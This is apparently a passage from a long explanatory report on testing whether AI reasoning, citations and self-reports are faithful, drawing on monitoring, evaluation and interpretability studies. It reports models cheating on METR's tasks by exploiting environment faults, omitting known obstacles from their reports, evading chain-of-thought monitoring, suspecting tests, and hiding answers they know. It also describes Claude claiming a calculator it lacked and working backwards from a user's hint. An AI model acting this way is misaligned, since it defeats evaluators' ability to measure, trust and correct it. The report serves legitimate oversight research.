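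Astra's architecture adds to the concern because it uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

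The trend continued in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to documentation Zvi quotes. In December, AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its own pre-release tests.

Reasoning text can also show that a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. According to Exame, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. A tester who sees such remarks knows that the model may have picked up the kind of signal that Santos-Grueiro's argument depends on. The absence of such remarks is weaker evidence, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

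### Three time horizons for one model

If the environment logs an agent's actions, the log shows which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, regardless of what the agent wrote about them. The log can show whether the agent followed a valid procedure, which checking the finished work often can't.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw how much this can matter when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this measures how long a person would need for the tasks that an agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can run.

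Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. Some of these runs passed the automatic checks, so METR had to decide how to treat them. The last column gives the assumption about Sol's ability that each choice involves.

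| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this assumes about the cheated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have done them properly |
| Discarded the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks |
| Counted it as success | over 270 hours | not given | Sol could have done them properly |

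METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is 24 times the lowest and far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that approach is less neutral than it looks.

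This is another case of overdetermination, because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to do it honestly, and the record shows only what it did. Counting cheating as failure is right when deciding whether to rely on Sol's work, since those runs didn't follow the instructions, but it may greatly underestimate the most that Sol could do. Rerunning the cheated tasks with the faults repaired would help, though METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

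The 11.3-hour figure also depends on METR catching the cheating, since any run where it missed cheating counted as a success. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning as well as its actions, and found the misconduct fairly overt. It finds this reassuring, partly because OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought. Such training would have encouraged the model to hide its intentions. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to conceal it.

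An agent's report on its own work needs checking against the log, because each statement can be true while the report as a whole hides that the agent never solved the problem. According to the documentation that Zvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported what they had done.

### Reading the actions and the reasoning together

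A monitor can miss more violations when it sees a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. In a security simulation by the UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Exame mentions other tests in which the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. It had little chance to test this on the full reasoning because OpenAI temporarily asked it to process that text only with OpenAI's models.

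At least two other explanations are possible. The reasoning may have made the actions look innocent to the monitor, or the extra text may have made the evidence harder to find. A tester could separate these by pairing the same actions with irrelevant text of the same length. Length would be the likely cause if the monitor still missed about half the violations, whereas if it went back to missing about a fifth, the content of the reasoning would have misled it.

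## Evidence from inside the model

A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, and it can mislead readers. Researchers who have the model's weights can instead record or change the numbers it computes while producing the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss argue that this is necessary because inputs and outputs alone don't reveal whether a citation is faithful.

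### Probes, patching and attribution graphs

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain the method with statements about the sizes of countries. A researcher runs the model on "China is bigger than the Vatican" and saves the activations with the label "true". The researcher does the same for many other sentences, labeling false ones such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary" as "false". The probe learns to predict the labels from the activations, without seeing the sentences. If it also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information that correlates with truth.

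A correlation doesn't show that the model uses this information. The probe may also have picked up something other than truth, such as whether most people believe the statement. Friedman and Duede describe an early probe, trained only on affirmative statements, that failed on negated ones.

*Activation patching* tests for causes. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a model that has to name the capital of Uganda, once with a document that says it is Kampala and once with an irrelevant document. With the first document, the model tends to add a citation after its answer. With the other, it tends to end the sentence. Let d be the model's score for the bracket that opens a citation minus its score for a full stop. The effect of a patch is then:

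(d after the patch − d with the irrelevant document) ÷ (d with the relevant document − d with the irrelevant document)

Suppose d is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation from the first run into the second raises d from −4 to −2, the patch has restored 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, of the difference. Nothing else changed, so the activation must have caused the shift.

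An *attribution graph* shows which of a model's internal features contributed to an output and how they affected one another. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They replaced part of the model with a more readable version containing 30 million features, and traced how the active features affected one another on a given prompt. They then removed the minor features and grouped the rest by hand.

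One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that a model could learn from text where the two names often appear together.

The graph describes the replacement model, which imitates Claude imperfectly, so the graph is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers tested this hypothesis by changing the features in Claude. Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer "Sacramento". The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they saw these results, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

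| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predicts a property from activations | Correlation: the activations contain information about the property |
| Patching | Swaps an activation and checks the output | Cause: the activation affects the output |
| Attribution graph | Traces features through a simplified copy of the model | A hypothesis about causes, which needs an intervention in the real model |

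### Calculating, bluffing and working backwards

Lindsey and colleagues used the method on written reasoning in which Claude had to work out a number. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64 to get it, so the written step was faithful.

Claude couldn't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423, but it gave a figure and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation. In another version of the problem, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The final answer was 5 times the cosine, and Claude wrote 0.8 for the cosine, the value needed to reach 4. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, so a lenient grader might have accepted the step.

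The evidence that Claude worked backwards is stronger than the evidence that it bluffed. Suppressing the features for 4 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8, which confirms that those features helped produce that answer. The evidence for the bluff is that the graph shows no calculation, but the graph is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues accept that Claude may have done something they couldn't see, such as favouring values near 1 or −1, where cosines are most common.

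The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning always ended at the new suggestion, while in the square root problem it kept finding that the root of 64 was 8. This counterfactual test shows that Claude relied on the hint in the cosine problem, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations. The graph also shows how Claude used the hint, which was to divide the suggested answer by 5. It doesn't explain why Claude attended to the hint, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given.

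The clearest case of a sound but unfaithful explanation is a simple sum. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated that the total was near 92 and separately worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. It combined these results to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process.

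The same "6 plus 9" features were active when Claude predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number. Replacing them with "9 plus 9" features changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, so they perform that part of the addition. The answer of 95 is therefore grounded in the two numbers, even though the account of how Claude reached it is wrong.

Graphs can also give evidence that an answer has the right basis. In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and Claude suggests asking about visual disturbances. The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, mostly because of the pregnancy and then the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis in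 the graph, a bile duct or gallbladder problem. In another case, Claude suggested asking a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain. Both symptoms contributed to features for heart failure, which helped produce the suggestion. Features for acute coronary syndrome also helped, but his listed symptoms contributed only weakly to them, so that part of the basis is less clear, even though a doctor might have approved this question and the one about visual disturbances equally.

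These cases are selected successes. The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The cases show that a model can calculate an answer, make one up or work backwards, but not how often it does each.

### Networks that draw the same picture

Looking inside two systems can reveal differences even when their outputs match completely. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every pixel. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to vary further. The researchers used standard training to make others that reproduced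 the same pictures.

The evolved and conventionally trained networks had very different internal structures. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth. Similar changes to the conventionally trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*, because it splits up information that belongs together and mixes information that should be separate.

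This is a real example of behavioural equivalence, which for language models is usually only a thought experiment. But the two networks differ in how they organise a picture, and neither relies on the wrong evidence. They are also tiny, so they provide little evidence of how often language models with matching answers differ inside.

### Would the model have given the same answer anyway?

Standard hint tests leave out answers that match the hint but that the model would have given anyway. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to distinguish these answers from identical ones caused by the hint. They asked three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to each option in turn. They labelled an answer *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, and *aligned* if it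 had already chosen that option without the hint. They used a keyword filter to exclude reasoning that mentioned the hint.

Probes using activations from the end of the written reasoning separated the two groups better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole text. Probes using activations from before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano. When these early probes also had to rule out cases in which the model would resist the hint, their AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

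The hint also left traces that the text didn't show. For one model and dataset, a probe on a middle layer identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end. In between, its accuracy fell close to chance (25%). Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, although it may just be preparing to name an option.

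The probes may be detecting something simpler than reliance on the hint. In every aligned case, the hint names the option that the model prefers anyway, so a probe could succeed by detecting that preference. The preference would be a good predictor of what the model would have said without the hint, but it wouldn't show that the hint played no part in the actual answer, because the hint and the preference may each have been enough to produce it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes use and whether those features have any causal role.

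### Can activations reveal that the image went unused?

*Mirage Probes* tried a similar approach with images. The researchers asked vision models each question with and without its image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, it said it couldn't answer. To make the two groups as similar as possible, they reworded each question four times and looked for cases where different wordings of the same question about the same image got different labels.

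They then trained probes to predict the label from activations recorded with the image present. As a control, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe and this text classifier on the matched questions, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model and method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, activations | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
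| Ovis2.5-2B, response text | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters), activations | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters), response text | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

The activations contain some information that the words don't, most clearly on the radiology questions in VQA-RAD. But the probe is wrong about a quarter of the time at best, so a radiologist can't rely on it to check whether a model used the X-ray.

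Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached between 71% and 97%. This result is less impressive than it looks because the probe may be measuring much the same similarity that the researchers used to assign the labels. The labels depend on how similar the two responses are, and similar responses tend to produce similar activations.

The labels also share the main weakness of blind baselines, so the probe learns to treat an unchanged answer as a mirage even if the model used the image. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are a rough proxy and that their central result is only correlational.

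The researchers also propose that there are two kinds of mirage. A model may answer from patterns in the wording, or it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. If so, removing questions with revealing wording would deal with only the first kind. The idea would explain why the probes did best on VQA-RAD, where a judge model classified 98% of the questions behind mirage-like responses as requiring the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. But accuracy did not improve when the researchers trained separate probes on questions that did and didn't seem to require the image, and the two kinds remain a hypothesis.

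### How a model decides to add a citation

Planting a few words moved a citation, which suggested that models choose sources partly by matching words. Van Dort and Heuss looked for the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model simple factual questions with either a supporting document or an irrelevant one, and told it to cite the document only if it used that document in its answer. They patched activations between the two runs.

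No single component controlled the decision to cite. Copying one component's activation from the run with the supporting document usually restored only 10% to 30% of the tendency to cite. But corrupting the output of one *attention head*, a component that moves information between words, removed over 60% of that tendency. The researchers conclude that citing requires several conditions to hold at once.

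Swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. The model seems to mark the name there as one that has already appeared in the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citations depend heavily on this shallow matching of names, and that the decision to cite can run alongside the process that produces the answer without depending on it.

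The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The supporting document contained both the name and the answer, and the irrelevant one contained neither, so the comparison can't show whether the model matched the name or found the answer. A careful reader would also look for "Uganda" first. A better control would be a document that mentions Uganda's lakes but not its capital. If the model still cited that document for "Kampala", and the same components were responsible, that would be much stronger evidence of shallow matching.

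Strengthening the components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On HotpotQA, where a correct citation had to include every necessary document and no others, strengthening the same components raised the rate of fully correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%.

These interventions show that the components control whether the model cites, but they don't make the citations faithful. On HotpotQA, the share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, so some of the components may help the model use the documents as well. Van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produces its answers, so they could not tell whether that process overlaps with citing.

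### Wrong answers that hide knowledge

Content-only scoring gives a zero both to a model that doesn't know the answer and to one that knows it but answers wrongly because of an instruction or its training. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) separates these cases by adapting the Concealed Information Test from forensic science. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger physical response to the true one.

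The version for language models uses multiple-choice questions. Dingeto first takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, he subtracts the average activation at the wrong options from the activation at the right option. The average of these differences is a direction, w:

w = average over questions of (activation at the right option − average activation at the wrong options)

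For a new question, the method takes the option whose activation points furthest along w as the one the model recognises. In one model, ten known questions were enough to find a usable direction. The table shows how often the method picked the right answer on questions where a model was hiding it and on questions the model couldn't answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Hidden answers | Unknown answers |
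|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 70% to 87% | 28% to 40% |
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Required a password to answer correctly | 93% | about 30% |
| Altered by circuit-breaking, a technique for blocking harmful answers | 90% | about 30% |

Dingeto got a different result with *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove knowledge. One model's recognition of the right answers fell from 85% to 39%, close to its 35% on questions it had never been able to answer. The method therefore distinguishes a model that is hiding an answer from one that lacks it. It doesn't show whether missing knowledge was erased or never learned, and it fails on models trained to evade it.

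The direction has some effect on answers. When Dingeto added it to the activations at a wrong option, one model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when he added random directions. The change usually didn't alter the answer, though, and he doesn't claim that the model needs this direction to answer correctly.

In practice, an auditor also has to decide which wrong answers are suspicious without knowing the right ones. On the model that Dingeto trained to hide answers, the internal measure had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for clues in the model's outputs. The figures were 0.89 and 0.85 on the model with a password, and 0.85 and 0.86 on the circuit-broken model. Combining the two measures gave 0.93 and 0.90 on those last two models, better than either alone. Output clues were informative there because both models gave their false answers with low confidence. The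 internal measure had its clearest advantage on models that gave false answers confidently.

### When several mechanisms fit one network

Suppose a network correctly reports whether exactly one of two statements is true. It could check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true. The outputs would be the same, but we can hope that looking inside the network could show which method it uses.

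In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Different sets of components could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and the same set could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

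To test whether a network follows an algorithm, a researcher maps each step of the algorithm to a pattern of activations, swaps those patterns between inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general assumptions, almost any algorithm will pass this test if the mapping can be as complicated as the researcher likes. They also found mappings that passed perfectly for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

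In such cases, the mapping itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, but they will then miss any real mechanism that stores information in a more complex form. Méloux and colleagues point to another approach, which requires an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

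Non-uniqueness matters less for grounding when the question is only what the answer depends on. Both ways of checking the two statements use both of them, so a researcher can establish that the network depends on each without knowing which method it follows. Similarly, two graphs could differ on how Claude represents Texas but both show that the answer depends on the state. Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for claims about method, such as whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or followed a learned association, because both descriptions may pass the available tests.

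### Why internal measures need behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't work out what an internal pattern means without studying behaviour in many settings. Their paper is mostly about whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. People can *accept* a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as when an engineer plans for twice the load she expects on a bridge. A pattern that guides a model's answers could correspond to belief or acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the practical stakes, which should affect what someone accepts but not what they believe. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't make that distinction.

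A similar argument in neuroscience uses the example of electric fish. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed that prey produce much more local signals, and when scientists applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Probes for grounding get their labels from behavioural tests. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed the hint, *Mirage Probes* removed the image, and Dingeto checked what each model answered when it wasn't hiding anything. A systematic mistake in the test becomes a mistake in the labels, and the probe learns to repeat it. The problem is most serious for overdetermined answers.

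One reply is that researchers have much better internal access to language models than to people. Friedman and Duede quote two philosophers, Goldstein and Levinstein, who say that behavioural evidence about models is limited while internal access is perfect. But seeing all of a model's numbers doesn't settle what they mean. Méloux and colleagues could inspect every weight in their tiny networks and still found several explanations.

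A better reply is that interventions depend less on labels. Swapping one set of activations for another changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and would have done so whatever the researchers had called them. But this result is informative because Sacramento is the capital of California, so the evidence still includes the model's output. The result supports combining internal evidence with evidence from outputs. Friedman and Duede would accept that, since they think internal methods are worth pursuing but don't expect them to provide most of the answer.

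Behavioural tests also have limits. A model that hides an answer and one that doesn't know it can respond identically throughout a test, and an auditor may be able to distinguish them only by their activations. Behavioural tests also require altered inputs, while a probe can examine a single answer in ordinary use. This is probably the main practical advantage of internal measures, but it holds only while new cases resemble those on which researchers checked the probe. Researchers can also run checks by planting a known concept in a model's activations. Outsiders can't use these internal methods on closed models unless the developer gives them access.

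The claim that nobody can judge faithfulness from behaviour is therefore too strong. Editing a document can show that an answer depends on it, and the cited studies of internal mechanisms rely on similar comparisons. Internal evidence adds the most when either of two bases would have been enough to produce the answer. For the Dallas question, removing parts of the prompt couldn't show whether Claude had used the step through Texas or the shortcut. The graph shows that both contributed, and the swap to California confirms that the Texas step could determine the answer. To test whether that step was also necessary, a researcher would have to suppress it and see whether the shortcut alone still produced "Austin". Even if it did, Claude might have used both when neither was suppressed.

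## Experiments in which the true basis is known

To measure how well a method detects the basis of an answer, researchers need answers whose basis they already know. They rarely know it for ordinary outputs, and labels made by removing an image or a hint are unreliable when an answer has more than one sufficient basis. Researchers can get more reliable labels by creating the basis themselves. They can plant a concept in a model's activations, train a hidden preference into its weights, or replace a date in a document, as Abbas and colleagues did to test citations.

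Models' reports about themselves are the main test case because there is no document to check them against. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is right, but it may only be repeating a phrase it learned in training.

### When a self-report counts as introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their definition doesn't require consciousness.

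Comșa and Shanahan apply their criterion to two reports by Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times, something it had no way to do. They reject this case because the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

The other report concerned *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Users can change it for each conversation, so a model can't have learned the current value in training. At a low temperature, Gemini estimated that its temperature was low because its recent responses had been consistent and accurate. Comșa and Shanahan accept this kind of inference as a minimal example of introspection, since the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report. However, given the same prompt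 at a high temperature, Gemini denied having the setting, so a model that always answered "low" would have done just as well.

Anyone who read Gemini's responses could have made the same inference. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses a stricter definition that excludes such cases. It has four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would lead to a different description.
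- **Internality:** the influence stays inside the model and doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before reporting it, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

To illustrate the fourth criterion, Lindsey imagines a researcher who stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become more likely. The table shows which criterion rules out each example.

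| Report | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|
| Gemini says it read its poem aloud | Accuracy |
| A model repeats a learned description of its architecture | Grounding |
| Gemini infers its temperature from its own text | Internality |
| A stimulated model says it is thinking about love | Metacognitive representation |

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested Claude models with *concept injection*, which works as follows:

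1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The result is a vector that represents "dust".
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the vector to the activations at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply.
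5. Repeat the conversation without an injection to count false alarms.

Another model judged the replies. A reply passed only if it was coherent, answered yes, identified the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have worked out the answer from what it had already written about dust.

Claude Opus 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A correct "yes" is therefore strong evidence that the report depended on the injected state. But if a model detected one injection in five and never gave a false alarm, its "no" would reduce the odds of an injection by only a fifth.

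Lindsey checked two simpler explanations. Injection didn't increase the rate of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias toward saying yes. The other possibility was that the vector made the model more likely to discuss dust, and claiming to detect a thought was an easy way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

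In many failures, the concept affected the reply without the model recognising it. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Successful replies often also described how the thought felt, but Lindsey could not check those details because the experiment establishes only which concept was present.

A grounded self-report can also be false. Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into a model's earlier reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model said it had meant to say the word. This answer was grounded because it depended on the model's internal state, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word.

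### Detection in open models

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, only while it processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording. They stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The model therefore had no odd text or continuing disturbance to detect, and could use only traces left in its stored activations.

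With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Someone who had tried only the plain question would have concluded that the model could detect almost nothing.

The effect of the document didn't carry over to every model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Injection barely changed answers to easy, unrelated factual questions, but it shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under some prompts, it shifted these answers more than answers about the injection itself. Part of the effect may therefore be that injection changes answers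 the model is unsure about.

A question with more than two possible answers is harder to get right through a general bias. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) showed models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier text of its own to draw on.

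The table gives results with the labels 0 to 9 in order. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Located an injected concept | Located a random vector of the same size | Said "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 1% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 7% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 0% | 93% |

Other labels gave different results. When the digits were in random order, Llama output "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection, so it usually gave a false positive.

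Zou and colleagues patched activations and found two groups of attention heads. Thirty-two "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router" heads influenced which position it named. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one word and the router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router's word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's word in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the location.

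Zou and colleagues take this as indirect support for the fourth criterion, because the models didn't turn the disturbance straight into a label. That is reasonable, but the gate could be as simple as a threshold for how unusual an activation looks. They argue against a general detector of unusual activity because random vectors produced no more reports than clean trials did. However, they had picked the 300 concepts in each model's English vocabulary that it located best, but hadn't selected the random vectors. A fairer comparison would use unselected concepts. The experiment shows that these models can report some internal changes, but the success rates don't apply to concepts in general.

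### Preferences learned from choices alone

Concept injection puts a model in a state it would not enter in ordinary use. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau studied something closer to normal learning. They used a setup from Plunkett and colleagues' *Self-Interpretability* (2025), in which a model learns to make choices for fictional characters whose preferences it never sees stated.

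One character is Gregor Samsa, who is choosing a washing machine. He has a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as noise and price. The score of a machine is:

U = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) ÷ (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here, pᵢ is the weight on an attribute, xᵢ is the machine's value for it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. Training teaches the model to pick the machine with the higher score. If Gregor's weight on noise is −100, for example, the model learns to choose the quieter machine for him unless other attributes outweigh the noise.

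The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind the model's choices, and in separate conversations they asked the model to state the weights. *Decision performance* is the correlation between the estimated weights and the true weights. *Report accuracy*, which Atkinson and colleagues call "faithfulness", is the correlation between the estimated weights and the stated weights. They use "grounding" for the separate question of whether a report arises from the process it describes.

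The true weights were random because common sense can make reports accurate by coincidence. Before this training, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 models described their own choices better than chance. Common sense could lead a model both to choose quiet washing machines and to say that noise matters, without the report depending on how it chose. It would not help the model report accurately on a character who happens to like noise.

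The main experiment trained Qwen3-32B on 100 characters and compared two points in the training.

| Training steps | Decision performance | Report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model's decisions improved slightly and its reports went from poor to good, although the researchers never trained it to report anything. A test of the decisions alone would have shown little difference between the two versions.

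To find out what had changed inside the model, Atkinson and colleagues removed what it had learned, layer by layer. This was easy because they had trained it with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to each of its 64 layers. In the later version of the model, choices and reports both responded to removals five or six layers closer to the start of the network than in the previous version, so the information about preferences had apparently moved in that direction. They suggest that the model already had ways to put information into words, but could use them only on information that was available early enough.

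They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. Training all the layers produced inaccurate reports, while training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made the reports much more accurate. Training only the later layers left report accuracy at about zero or below, so the improvement wasn't just from changing fewer weights. The researchers don't know why the information moves earlier during ordinary training.

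### Comparing how a model decides with how it reports

An accurate report could still be ungrounded if it doesn't depend on what produced the model's choices. A model might learn Gregor's preferences twice from the same examples, once in a form that guides its choices and once in a form that it can describe. Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence against this by checking whether the same parts of the model were involved in both choosing and describing.

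The researchers froze the versions from 1,000 and 3,000 steps and trained a small new adapter on each for a single character that neither had seen. They kept 32 matched pairs. Both models in each pair had decision performance of at least 0.9, but report accuracy was below 0.3 for the model built on the 1,000-step version and above 0.9 for the one built on the 3,000-step version.

They next estimated how much each component of the new adapter contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, using an approximation to patching. The *attribution similarity* compares the two sets of scores. For an adapter with two components, let d₁ and d₂ be their contributions to decisions and r₁ and r₂ their contributions to reports:

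similarity = (d₁r₁ + d₂r₂) ÷ (√(d₁² + d₂²) × √(r₁² + r₂²))

| Contributions to decisions | Contributions to reports | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 6 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 and 5 | 0.32 |
| 3 and 0 | 0 and 5 | 0 |

In the top row, both tasks use the components in the same proportions, and the larger numbers for reports make no difference. In the bottom row, each task uses a different component. Real adapters have many more components, but the calculation is the same.

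The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate models, the components that mattered most for both reports and decisions were at layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reports also relied most on layer 38, but decisions relied most on layer 49.

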